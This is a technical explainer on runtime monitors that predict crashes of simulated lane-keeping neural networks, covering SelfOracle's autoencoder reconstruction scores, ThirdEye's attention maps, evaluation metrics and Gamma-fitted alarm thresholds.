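# Predicting failures of simulated lane-keeping neural networks with autoencoders and attention maps

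## Lane-keeping networks, driving simulators and the failures to be predicted

A lane-keeping network is a neural network that turns the image from a car's front camera into a steering angle. It handles one part of self-driving, keeping the car in its lane, and learns to do this by imitating a human driver. Given an image unlike anything in its training data, such as a snow-covered road, the network still outputs an angle, with no indication that the angle may be bad. Software-testing researchers have therefore built monitors, which are separate programs that run beside the driving network and raise an alarm when they predict that the car will crash or leave the road within seconds. The alarm should come early enough for a human driver or a backup system to take over.

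*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presented SelfOracle, a monitor that scores how unusual the camera images look. The monitor DeepGuard also works from the images. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) presented a monitor of the same name that instead scores maps of the pixels that drive the steering output. Most of the testing has taken place in simulators, on a handful of tracks and with a few small networks, so the meaning of any detection rate depends a good deal on those networks and tracks.

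### Learning to steer by imitation

The usual driving network in this work is NVIDIA's DAVE-2. To train it, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues collected about 72 hours of ordinary human driving (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Three cameras behind the windscreen filmed the road while a computer logged the driver's steering. For each image, the network proposes a steering command, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the mean squared difference between that command and the driver's. The driver's steering is the only training signal, and the images have no labels for lane markings or road edges.

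A network trained only on recordings of good driving slowly drifts off the road, because competent drivers are rarely half out of the lane and the recordings contain almost no examples of getting back in. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images that showed the car shifted sideways or rotated. Some came from the left and right cameras, and the rest were made by geometrically distorting the nearest camera's image. They labelled each image with a command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds.

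The network is small, with about 250,000 parameters in five convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and three fully connected layers. Once trained, it needs only the centre camera. It bases each steering decision on the current frame alone, according to a reply in the discussion of NVIDIA's *End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another.

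The monitoring studies use this design but not NVIDIA's trained network. For SelfOracle, Stocco and colleagues drove ten laps on each of three simulated tracks themselves, in both directions, and trained their own DAVE-2 on the resulting 124,638 images. The ThirdEye experiments reused that trained network, but the two papers describe it differently. The SelfOracle paper reports three convolutional and five fully connected layers, while the ThirdEye paper reports five of each. Neither matches NVIDIA's network, which has five convolutional and three fully connected layers. The discrepancy matters little for a monitor that reads only the images, but more for ThirdEye, whose scores are computed from the network itself.

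The SelfOracle tests also use two networks called Epoch and Chauffeur. Both come from a public competition that the online-course company Udacity ran on real dashboard footage. Chauffeur finished third and Epoch sixth, according to *DeepTest* (2017), which introduced a method for finding steering errors by distorting driving images. Epoch is a single convolutional network, like DAVE-2. Chauffeur uses one network to extract features from each image and a second, recurrent network to compute the steering angle from the features of the last 100 frames.

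### Why no single steering angle counts as a failure

Steering errors are harder to define than classification errors. A network that classifies handwritten digits is wrong if it labels a 7 as a 1, but there is usually no single correct steering angle for an image, because a car can take the same bend a little wide or a little tight and still be safe. The tolerance for error is therefore a matter of judgement. *DeepTest*, for instance, reports a fault only when the squared error on a distorted image exceeds a chosen multiple of the network's usual error. Raising that multiple reduces false reports but causes the method to miss more real faults.

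A more basic difficulty is that each steering command moves the car and so changes the next image, which determines the next command. Errors too small to matter individually can add up. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens with three networks from the Udacity competition, including Chauffeur, in 90 driving scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial simulator. Each network first predicted steering angles for a fixed sequence of images, without controlling the car, and passed if its average error stayed below 2.5°. It then drove the same scenario and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. The two limits correspond because a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h moves about a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

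Chauffeur passed the fixed-image test in 75 scenarios but failed 57 of those when it drove. The other two networks showed the same pattern, with 40 and 53 such cases. In one scenario the error never reached 1° on any image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The reverse, a bad score on the images followed by acceptable driving, occurred in only two of the 270 comparisons, both times because the road was too short for the car to drift further. The networks were trained on real footage in sunshine and then tested in simulated rain, snow and fog, so the counts overstate how often they fail in conditions like those they were trained in. That mismatch does less to explain why almost all the disagreements were passes on the images followed by failures on the road.

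Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, also found that two networks with identical prediction error can differ greatly in how well they drive. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on longer and more complicated routes in the CARLA simulator and found an even weaker link between error on recorded data and actual driving.

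Researchers who monitor lane-keeping networks define failure at the level of the car. The SelfOracle paper defines a misbehaviour as a breach of the whole system's requirements caused by the network's outputs. That could include an uncomfortable ride, such as jerky steering or weaving about the centre line, but Stocco and colleagues count only collisions and departures from the road. These are the most serious failures and the easiest for a simulator to record unambiguously.

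### The simulators

Recorded driving data is of little use for testing a monitor because the public image collections contain no crashes. Testing one requires letting the car fail, which is cheaper and safer in a simulator.

Most of the studies use Udacity's simulator, which is built on the Unity game engine. A single car drives around a closed track with no traffic. In training mode, a person steers while the simulator records the images and the steering; in autonomous mode, a network steers. The simulator came with two tracks, and Stocco and colleagues added a third, so there are lake, jungle and mountain courses. They capped the speed at 30 mph. They also wrote an extension that changes the light from day to night and adds rain, fog or snow of varying strength, so that a network trained in sunshine can be tested in conditions that were not in its training data.

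The program detects failures with a standard feature of game engines, which registers every contact between the car's body and another object. Contact with the road surface means the car is on the track, and contact with anything else means it has crashed or left the road. After a failure, the program puts the car back at the next waypoint and continues the drive. One simulated drive can therefore yield many misbehaviours, but they are hardly independent, because they come from the same network on the same track.

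The Donkey Car simulator, part of an open-source project for building small self-driving model cars, has a smaller role in this research, mainly as a check on findings from the Udacity tracks. Like the Udacity simulator, it puts a single car on a closed track.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested how well simulated images can stand in for real ones by pairing 92 simulated sequences with stretches of real video that called for similar steering. For two networks, the average error differed by less than 1° between the real and simulated versions. For Chauffeur, the gap was about 2°, and a third of the pairs differed by more than the 2.5° limit. These results are moderately reassuring about PreScan, a high-fidelity commercial simulator, but they are indirect evidence at best for the simpler Udacity simulator. They also concern errors on single images, which the same study showed do little to predict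 where the car ends up.

### Two causes of failure, and two kinds of monitor

A car steered by a lane-keeping network can leave the road for two reasons. The first is unfamiliar surroundings, such as snow when the network was trained in sunshine. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution inputs, and they call the conditions the network was trained in its nominal conditions. The second reason is a fault in the network itself, which can arise when its developers use too little data, wrong labels or badly chosen training settings. A car with a faulty network can miss a bend on a sunny track that it has driven many times. The ThirdEye study follows the safety standard ISO/PAS 21448 in separating "external unknown" from "internal uncertain" conditions. SelfOracle was tested only in unfamiliar surroundings, while ThirdEye was also tested on mutants, which are networks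 made faulty on purpose.

The monitors learn from normal driving alone, because nobody has a representative set of failures to train them on. Unexpected conditions are by definition unknown beforehand, and if developers did have images of them, they would do better to train the driving network on those images. The monitors build a statistical model of the images, or of the network's internal signals, during normal driving and raise an alarm when the current ones differ too much from it.

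A monitor of this sort detects unusual signals, which are only a proxy for danger. It may raise a false alarm in light drizzle that the network handles well, and it will miss a failure that begins with ordinary-looking signals.

What a monitor can detect also depends on its inputs. SelfOracle and DeepGuard are black-box monitors, which use the camera images and have no access to the driving network's internals. The same monitor design can therefore be used with any driving network without changing the network, which is convenient when a supplier keeps the internals secret. But if a badly trained network drives on a sunny track, the images match what the monitor learned to treat as normal, so it can't detect a problem until the car is already out of position. The monitor and the driving network are also trained separately, so an image that is hard for one may be easy for the other.

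A white-box monitor uses the network's internals. ThirdEye computes how strongly each pixel affects the steering output, so it may detect a faulty network even when the images are ordinary. However, a white-box monitor needs full access to the network and must be fitted to it. Simpler internal signals exist, such as a classifier's output probabilities, but a steering network does not produce these, and Stocco and colleagues note that they are unreliable in complex networks anyway.

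Aich and colleagues provide some separate evidence that a network's internals hold useful information about failure. They ran each driving network several times on the same image with random parts of the network switched off, and gave more weight to errors on images where the outputs disagreed. The weighted error's correlation with actual driving was over 13% higher than that of earlier measures. However, they aimed to rate whole networks in advance, which is easier than predicting a crash three seconds ahead.

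### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

To score a monitor, researchers cut the recording of a drive into short windows of frames. Some windows come shortly before a misbehaviour and the rest are normal. An alarm in a window of the first sort is a true positive (TP), and silence there is a false negative (FN). An alarm in a normal window is a false positive (FP), and silence there is a true negative (TN). Four measures follow from these counts:

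- Recall, R = TP/(TP + FN), is the share of misbehaviours that the monitor predicted.
- The false-positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), is the share of normal windows with an alarm.
- Precision, P = TP/(TP + FP), is the share of alarms that were right.
- F1 = 2PR/(P + R) combines precision and recall with equal weight.

The ThirdEye study prefers F3 = 10PR/(9P + R) because a missed crash is far worse than an annoyed driver. In terms of counts, F3 = 10TP/(10TP + 9FN + FP), so one missed misbehaviour weighs as much as nine false alarms.

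This invented example has 100 windows that precede a misbehaviour and 2,000 normal ones. The first two columns show the same monitor at two thresholds, and it raises an alarm when the score is above the threshold. The third shows a device that sounds an alarm in every window.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | Constant alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| FN | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| FP | 200 | 20 | 2,000 |
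| TN | 1,800 | 1,980 | 0 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| F1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| F3 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

F1 is higher at the high threshold and F3 at the low one, so the choice of measure can determine which monitor ranks higher. Even the useless constant alarm has an F3 of 0.33. At the low threshold, more than two in three alarms are false despite a false-positive rate of only 0.10, because normal windows far outnumber the others. With 1,000 normal windows instead of 2,000, the same monitor's precision would rise from 0.29 to 0.44. Precision and F-scores are therefore not directly comparable between studies with different proportions of normal windows.

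The area under the precision-recall curve does not require choosing a threshold. To compute it, one plots precision against recall at every threshold and measures the area under the curve. A perfect monitor scores 1, while one that raises alarms at random scores roughly the share of windows that precede a misbehaviour. That share is about 0.05 in this example, so a score of 0.3 is about six times what random alarms would achieve, even though it looks low.

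## Scoring camera images by how badly an autoencoder rebuilds them

SelfOracle gives each camera image a score that should be low on familiar roads and high on unfamiliar ones. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses the image and then tries to rebuild it, and the score measures how much the result differs from the original. The autoencoder was trained only on images of normal driving, so a high score suggests that the car has encountered something new.

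### From an image to a score

An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder takes an image x, stored as a list of D numbers, and calculates a much shorter list z, called the code. The decoder calculates a full-size image x′ from the code alone. The driving networks in the SelfOracle study receive images of 66 by 200 pixels in three colour channels, so D = 39,600. Training adjusts the weights of both halves to bring x′ as close to x as possible across the training images. It needs no labels, because each image is its own target.

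The score is the mean squared difference between the two images. For an image W pixels wide and H pixels high with C colour channels, Stocco and colleagues define it as

d(x, x′) = (1/WHC) × Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

where the sum runs over every pixel position (i, j) and every channel c. Because of the squaring, one large difference counts for more than several small ones with the same total.

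Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels, two of sky above two of road, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the sky is always about 0.5 brighter than the road on sunny days, the autoencoder can encode each sunny image as one number. The encoder calculates the average brightness m, and the decoder sets the sky pixels to m + 0.25 and the road pixels to m − 0.25.

| | Image (sky, sky, road, road) | Code | Rebuilt image | Error |
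|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny road | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.005 |
| Snow-covered road | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Road at dusk | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.0, 0.0 | 0 |

On the sunny road, two pixels are off by 0.1, so the error is (0 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.005. In the snow image, all four pixels are off by 0.3 and the error is 18 times as large, because this decoder cannot produce a road brighter than the sky. The dusk image scores 0 even if every training image was taken at noon, because it follows the same pattern. The reconstruction error therefore measures how poorly an image fits the patterns that the code can express, and an image can fit them without resembling anything in the training data.

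Because the score is averaged over the whole image, it is better suited to detecting weather and darkness, which change most of the picture, than a small object in the road. An obstacle of 10 by 10 pixels covers less than 1% of a 66-by-200 image. If the decoder leaves it out and gets each of its pixels wrong by 0.5, the score rises by only about 0.002. A brightness error of 0.1 across an otherwise perfect rebuild produces a score of 0.01, about five times as much.

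### Why the code has to be short

With a code of four numbers, the toy autoencoder could store every pixel and return it unchanged. Sun, snow and dusk would all score 0, making the monitor useless. If the code is too short, the decoder returns much the same picture every time, and even ordinary bends score badly. A monitor needs clearly higher errors on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and a low average error in training does not guarantee this.

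A linear autoencoder with one hidden layer of N units learns the first N principal components of its training images, which are the N patterns that account for the most variation among them. Pomerleau, in *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, a paper from the early 1990s, used this result to explain why reconstruction error rises on new scenes. The hidden units produce the best code of their length for images like those in the training set. If an image varies in some other way, the code loses that variation and the decoder cannot restore it. The principal-component result holds only approximately for the non-linear networks that people use in practice.

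Pomerleau credited the success of his method to two restrictions, a small number of hidden units and a narrow range of training situations. The second restriction is a problem for a monitor meant for general driving. As a carmaker counts more kinds of road, weather and light as normal, the autoencoder must learn to rebuild more scenes, which makes it more likely to rebuild unfamiliar ones too.

Developers also cannot choose the code length that gives the widest gap, because they would need a representative set of unfamiliar images to measure it on. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), this limits all detectors that learn only from normal data. Developers can measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm and compare detectors on a given dataset, but they cannot establish what share of all unfamiliar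 inputs it would catch, even if it performs well in one unfamiliar condition such as simulated snow.

### Forerunners on a road vehicle and a robot

ALVINN, a small road-following network at Carnegie Mellon University, steered a test vehicle from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels. To find out when its steering could be trusted, Pomerleau added 960 outputs, one for each pixel, and trained the network to rebuild the image while it learned to steer, using the same hidden units for both tasks. The few hundred training images came from a person driving for about three minutes over a quarter to half a mile of road.

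Pomerleau measured reconstruction error as 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the pixel values of the original and rebuilt images, instead of using the squared error. Correlation ignores differences in overall brightness and contrast, which could vary even on a familiar road. If a rebuilt image is 0.1 too dark everywhere but otherwise perfect, its squared error is 0.01, while Pomerleau's measure gives 0. SelfOracle's formula counts these differences, so a change in exposure can raise its score unless the decoder reproduces the change.

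Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch that began as a single-lane path, like the training road, and turned into a two-lane street. At each point he compared the network's steering with a person's. The reconstruction error and the steering error had a correlation of 0.92. But this result comes from one short drive with one large change in the middle. A score that only distinguished the path from the street could produce a high correlation even if it identified risky moments on either one poorly.

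The system slowed the vehicle down when the reconstruction error was high. It also used a sharp rise in the error near an intersection marked on the map to help work out the vehicle's position. Pomerleau also ran networks trained for different roads side by side and let the one with the lowest reconstruction error steer, which allowed the vehicle to drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 mph.

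Pomerleau worried mainly that rebuilding the whole image would force the hidden units to store details irrelevant to steering. He had not seen this harm the driving, but he suggested using separate hidden units for the two tasks if it ever did. He wrote that it was an open question whether the reconstruction error would still predict steering errors after such a separation. SelfOracle's autoencoder shares no units with the driving network, so Pomerleau's 0.92 is little evidence of how well it should work.

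*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) applied the idea to a robot that navigates by camera. Richter's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes the network behind this work, which predicts collisions from raw images. When the autoencoder flagged an image as novel, the robot ignored the network's prediction and switched to a cautious default behaviour. In familiar kinds of surroundings, the robot moved 50% faster than one that was always cautious. It could also collect training data safely in new places, so it could start with no training and extend its range as it went.

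A false alarm did little harm here, since the robot only slowed to the speed it would have kept without the network. False alarms are a bigger problem for a lane-keeping car that hands control to a human driver every time it meets drizzle. Richter and Roy also needed the novelty score only to decide whether to trust a network that predicted collisions.

Lane-keeping researchers used autoencoders in other ways before SelfOracle. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues built one into the training of the driving network, partly to detect situations for which the network had too little training (*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection*, 2018). Their design is closer to Pomerleau's shared network than to a separate monitor.

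### SelfOracle's five reconstructors

Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle with five interchangeable networks, which they call reconstructors, and tested them against each other. Four rebuild the current image, and the fifth predicts it from earlier ones.

The simple autoencoder has a single hidden layer in which every unit connects to every pixel, so each number in the code controls a pattern that covers the whole picture. The rebuilt image is roughly a blend of these patterns, which works well for scenes laid out like those on the training tracks. The deep autoencoder has five fully connected layers, so it can combine patterns in more complicated ways and fit more varied images with a code of the same length. This flexibility may also help it rebuild unfamiliar images, in which case it would not widen the gap in reconstruction error between familiar and unfamiliar images.

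A convolutional autoencoder slides small filters across the image and alternates them with max-pooling layers, which shrink the result by keeping only the largest value in each small block. Its code can keep a coarse map of where things are in the image. Edges and textures look much the same in any scene, so a network that has learned to rebuild them locally may rebuild an unfamiliar road nearly as well as a familiar one. This could explain why it missed almost every misbehaviour in the tests, although Stocco and colleagues offer no explanation. It is probably not the whole reason, because in a comparison that didn't depend on the choice of threshold, its scores separated dangerous from normal windows only moderately worse than the other models' scores did.

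For each image, the encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, and the decoder rebuilds the image from a code drawn at random from that distribution. Training penalises distributions that are far from a standard bell curve. The random draw and the penalty make it hard to encode every detail precisely, so rebuilt images tend to be blurred. The blur is acceptable in a monitor as long as it affects all normal images to a similar degree.

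The fifth reconstructor is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from one frame to the next. It predicts the current frame from the previous k frames, and the score compares that prediction with the real image. The network cannot copy the current frame because it never receives it. But the simulator supplies 10 to 13 frames a second, and neighbouring frames are very similar. If the previous frames already show a white road, the network may well predict another white road, and the current frame will score as normal. The prediction error should be larger for changes that the earlier frames don't reveal, such as individual snowflakes or a sudden swerve.

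To help the autoencoders generalise, Stocco and colleagues altered 60% of the training inputs by flipping or shifting them, adding shadows or changing the brightness. They also included pictures from the car's left and right cameras. Without such variety, a harmless shadow might well set off an alarm. However, the variety also widens the range of images the monitor accepts. For example, an autoencoder trained on artificially darkened images will probably rebuild dusk better than one that was not.

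### From an unfamiliar image to a failing car

Reconstruction error measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds an image. Predicting a misbehaviour from a high error requires assuming that the driving network will steer badly enough on such images to put the car off the road.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) examined this assumption for image classifiers. It defines the scope of a network f as the set of inputs that f classifies correctly, D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where Ω(x) is the right answer. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on exactly the inputs outside this set. A novelty detector is instead meant to flag inputs that do not come from the training distribution, and these are the same for every network trained on the data, regardless of the network's accuracy.

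Even a perfect novelty detector would therefore raise false alarms in light snow that a lane-keeping network handles well, and give no warning when the network misses a bend on its sunny training track. Guérin and colleagues point out that the false alarms make a system less available and the missed errors make it less safe.

There is also no clear point at which images become unfamiliar as they get brighter, or as rain builds from a drizzle to a downpour. Guérin and colleagues brightened the photographs in CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and tested a classifier on them. Its accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4.

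These figures also show the limits of perfect novelty detection. Given 100 original images and 100 brightened by a factor of 3, rejecting all the brightened ones would catch 45 of the classifier's 51 or so errors (88%), but would also discard 55 correct answers. Guérin and colleagues ran this experiment in full on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs, using the known labels to simulate a flawless detector. Even when the unfamiliar images belonged to classes the network had never learned, so that every answer on them was wrong, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. It was lower still for altered images, such as blurred or brightened ones.

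They then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking for detecting novelty differed from the ranking for detecting errors. This is a reason not to choose between autoencoders by how well they distinguish sunshine from snow. The SelfOracle study avoids this fault by scoring its reconstructors on crashes and departures from the road.

It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to steering. D_f has no direct equivalent for a lane-keeping network because a bend has no single right steering angle. The closest equivalent would be the set of situations from which the car gets through the next few seconds safely, which depends on its speed, its position and the network's later decisions as well as the current image. Novelty and failure may therefore coincide less often.

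Stocco and colleagues found that SelfOracle raised more false alarms on tracks with added weather than on sunny ones. They attributed this to conditions that were unfamiliar but often too mild to cause a misbehaviour. They did not properly test for the opposite error, missing a misbehaviour in familiar conditions, because they had chosen driving networks that could complete several laps in sunshine without failing.

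Later work by the same research group is more critical. The main criticism of SelfOracle in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), which Stocco co-wrote, is that its autoencoder is connected to the driving network only through their shared training set. The paper presents ThirdEye as a white-box alternative. One version of ThirdEye applies an autoencoder to the pixel maps it uses, known as attention maps.

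A black-box monitor may still detect bad driving once the car is out of position. But SelfOracle's autoencoders were trained on images from the left and right cameras, which also film the road from off-centre. They may therefore treat the early part of a drift as normal, even though an alarm would be most useful then.

Some direct evidence suggests that the driving network holds information that is hard to extract from the image alone. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (the 2019 saliency-map study) trained a second network to predict the steering errors of PilotNet, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA. The second network made better predictions from attention maps than from the camera images. However, it learned from known steering errors, which SelfOracle does not use, and it predicted errors on single images, and such errors are a poor guide to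 crashes. Chen, Yoon and Shao, in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, likewise use information that the trained network has learned to judge whether an input is novel to that network.

Aviation research has since drawn the same distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, adopts Guérin and colleagues' view that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error, and treats inputs outside a network's scope as a separate monitoring target. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) goes further and proposes checking whether the internal features the network relies on are present. An image can look valid pixel by pixel and produce a confident output without activating them. Both papers concern novelty and scope in general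 rather than reconstruction error, but the objection plainly applies to a score calculated from pixels.

Black-box monitors have mostly practical advantages. They need no access to the driving network, and they run fast. SelfOracle's autoencoders take about 3 milliseconds per image, while a new frame arrives every 77 to 100 milliseconds. In the same study, DeepRoad, which compares each new image with stored training images, took about 45 milliseconds, and it slows down as the stored set grows. A SelfOracle autoencoder can also stay in use if a supplier replaces the driving network with one trained for the same conditions, but these advantages don't make an unfamiliar image a better predictor of a crash.

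## Turning a score into an alarm

A reconstruction error of 0.06 means little unless we know how much error is normal. SelfOracle's developers set the alarm threshold using only data from nominal driving. They choose a target false-alarm rate ε, such as 0.05, and find the threshold θ that only this share of nominal scores should exceed. The monitor raises an alarm whenever the score reaches θ. Because the calculation uses no crash data, ε limits false alarms on familiar roads but doesn't guarantee any level of recall.

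### Why the recorded scores are not enough

Stocco and colleagues fit a smooth curve, the Gamma distribution, to the nominal scores and read the threshold from it. They reject the simpler method of sorting the scores and picking the value that 5% of them exceed, because high errors are rare in nominal data. Above some score there are few recorded errors or none, and a simple count would put the false-alarm rate there at zero, although a longer drive might well produce a higher error. In *Predicting Safety-Critical Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Autoencoders*, a short summary of the same work, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues add that the curve's tail never quite reaches zero, so even a very high threshold gets an estimated false-alarm rate above zero.

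The advantage of fitting a curve over sorting the scores depends on ε. *Misbehaviour Prediction* (2019), an earlier technical report on SelfOracle, lists 41,546 training images from the centre camera, one of three, which is about an hour of driving. Of 41,546 scores, roughly 2,100 would lie above a 5% threshold and 415 above a 1% threshold, so sorting would work tolerably well at the two settings for which Stocco and colleagues publish results. Only about four would lie above the threshold for ε = 0.0001, which they mention as an example of an acceptable rate. The fitted curve is most useful at such low rates, but there are very few scores in that range to check it against.

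### Fitting the Gamma distribution

The Gamma distribution suits positive quantities that bunch around a typical value and have a longer tail on the high side. Its density at a reconstruction error e is

f(e) = β^α × e^(α−1) × exp(−βe) / Γ(α), for e > 0

The shape α determines how lopsided the curve is, and the rate β determines how far it stretches. Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractional numbers. Dividing by Γ(α) makes the total area under the curve 1. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is √α/β.

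Stocco and colleagues choose α and β by maximum likelihood, which means taking the values that make the recorded errors e₁, …, eₙ most probable. If the errors are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is

ℓ(α, β) = nα log β − n log Γ(α) + (α − 1) Σ log eᵢ − β Σ eᵢ

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = α/ē, where ē is the mean error. Substituting this into the derivative with respect to α leaves

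log α − ψ(α) = log ē − (1/n) Σ log eᵢ

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. No formula solves this for α, but Newton's method finds the answer in a few steps. The right-hand side measures how much the errors vary. It is zero if they are all equal, and a value of 0.034 gives a shape of about 15.

The published equations define β inconsistently. The density treats it as a rate, while the likelihood and the resulting estimate, β = ē/α, treat it as a scale, which is one divided by the rate. The example in the paper shows that Stocco and colleagues used a rate. For a variational autoencoder on the DAVE-2 images, they report α = 15 and β = 392. As a rate, 392 gives a mean error of 15/392 = 0.038. As a scale, it would give a mean of 5,880, which is far too large for these images. The inconsistency therefore does not affect the example, but anyone rebuilding the monitor should check whether their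 statistics software expects a rate (392) or a scale (1/392 = 0.00255).

The last step uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. The threshold is the point with an area of 1 − ε to its left:

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε)

For α = 15 and β = 392, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Target false-alarm rate ε | Threshold θ | θ divided by the mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.056 | 1.5 |
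| 0.01 | 0.065 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.076 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.086 | 2.3 |

Cutting the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% raises the threshold θ by only about a sixth, because the curve falls steeply in that range. A small error in θ can therefore change the false-alarm rate considerably.

### How much of the picture has to change

The change needed to reach θ depends on the scale of the pixel values, which the error formula doesn't specify. Image files usually store brightness from 0 to 255. On that scale, a mean squared error of 0.038 would mean that the autoencoder was typically off by a fifth of a brightness step, which is far too accurate for a network that compresses the image into a short code. SelfOracle's pixels must therefore be on a smaller scale, probably 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is √0.038, or about 0.2, which is plausible for a blurred picture.

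Suppose brightness is scaled from 0 to 1 and something new in the scene adds a squared error of 0.25 (an error of 0.5) at 1% of the pixels. The mean rises by 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, from 0.038 to 0.041, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The same error would have to affect about 7% of the pixels to raise an average image to the 5% threshold, and about 11% to raise it to the 1% threshold. If brightness is scaled from −1 to 1, an error of half the range has a squared error of 1, and the required shares of pixels fall to about 2% and 3%.

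A small object can therefore set off the alarm mainly in images that would score just below the threshold without it, so the same object might trigger the alarm on one bend but not on the next.

### Does the Gamma curve fit?

Stocco and colleagues justify the Gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error follows a normal distribution around zero, with its own variance. They conclude that the sum of the squared errors follows a Gamma distribution. This is exact only if the errors are independent and have equal variances. If the variances differ, the sum is a weighted sum of squared normal variables, which a Gamma distribution only approximates.

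The fitted shape suggests that the real errors are far from this ideal. If all 39,600 values in an image had independent errors of equal variance, the shape would be half that number, 19,800, and the score would typically vary by only 0.7% between images. A shape of 15 implies variation of 26%, as if an image had just 30 independent values. This is to be expected, because a misplaced road edge causes errors in many neighbouring pixels at once, and some stretches of track are harder to reconstruct than others.

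I would not throw out the Gamma curve on these grounds, since it can still be a convenient description of positive, lopsided data.

*Misbehaviour Prediction* reports good agreement between the curve and a histogram of the errors, but the curve seems to fit the tail less well. In the paper's plot of observed errors against those the curve predicts, the observed axis runs to 0.12 and the predicted axis only to 0.08. If some errors exceeded 0.11, they were much too large for the curve, which predicts errors of that size in only about one image in four million. A heavier tail would matter little at ε = 0.05, but at 0.0001 it could make false alarms many times more common than planned.

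The likelihood formula also assumes that the frames are independent, although neighbouring ones are nearly identical. An hour of driving therefore contains much less information than 41,546 independent scores would, which makes the threshold less certain. High scores also tend to cluster. For example, if the bridge on the lake track were always the hardest part to reconstruct and made up 5% of the lap, a monitor with ε = 0.05 could raise all its false alarms there, on every lap.

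Stocco and colleagues describe fitting the curve to errors on the autoencoder's own training images. This is also a problem because autoencoders usually rebuild those images slightly better than new images of the same road, which would make the threshold too low. The effect was probably small here, since the measured false-alarm rate on sunny tracks was close to 5% at ε = 0.05. Stocco and colleagues take that match as confirming the Gamma fit, and it is decent evidence for that one setting.

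### Averages and maxima

SelfOracle compares the mean score of the last k frames with the threshold θ, because one badly reconstructed frame has little effect on where the car goes. ThirdEye instead divides the drive into non-overlapping windows and takes the mean or maximum score in each.

Suppose nine frames in a window of ten score 0.038 and one scores 0.12. The mean is 0.046, which is below the 5% threshold of 0.056, while the maximum is far above it. If all ten frames score 0.058, the mean and the maximum are both slightly above the threshold. The maximum catches brief spikes that the mean can miss, including harmless ones.

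It also matters whether developers fit the threshold before or after averaging the scores. SelfOracle fits its threshold to single-frame scores and averages afterwards. Averages vary less than single scores, so the real false-alarm rate should be below ε. How far below depends on how similar the frames are. If the ten frames were identical, the rate would stay at 5%, but if they were independent, their mean would exceed the 0.056 threshold in fewer than one in a million windows.

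With the maximum, a single-frame threshold is too low. If 5% of single frames exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of ten independent frames does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, and for 30 frames it is 79%. ThirdEye therefore takes the maximum first and fits the Gamma curve to the window scores. For ten independent frames, this would raise the threshold from 0.056 to about 0.068. The window with one spike would still set off the alarm, but the window with a steady 0.058 no longer would. The pixel argument for the Gamma curve is even weaker here, because the maximum of several Gamma-distributed scores does not follow a Gamma distribution.

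The maximum reacts faster than the mean but needs a higher threshold, so only tests can show which predicts more misbehaviours. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* uses only the maximum, because the mean had given less promising results in earlier work. It also sets the window length from each simulation's frame rate instead of fixing it at 15 frames, which would cover more driving time on a slow computer than on a fast one.

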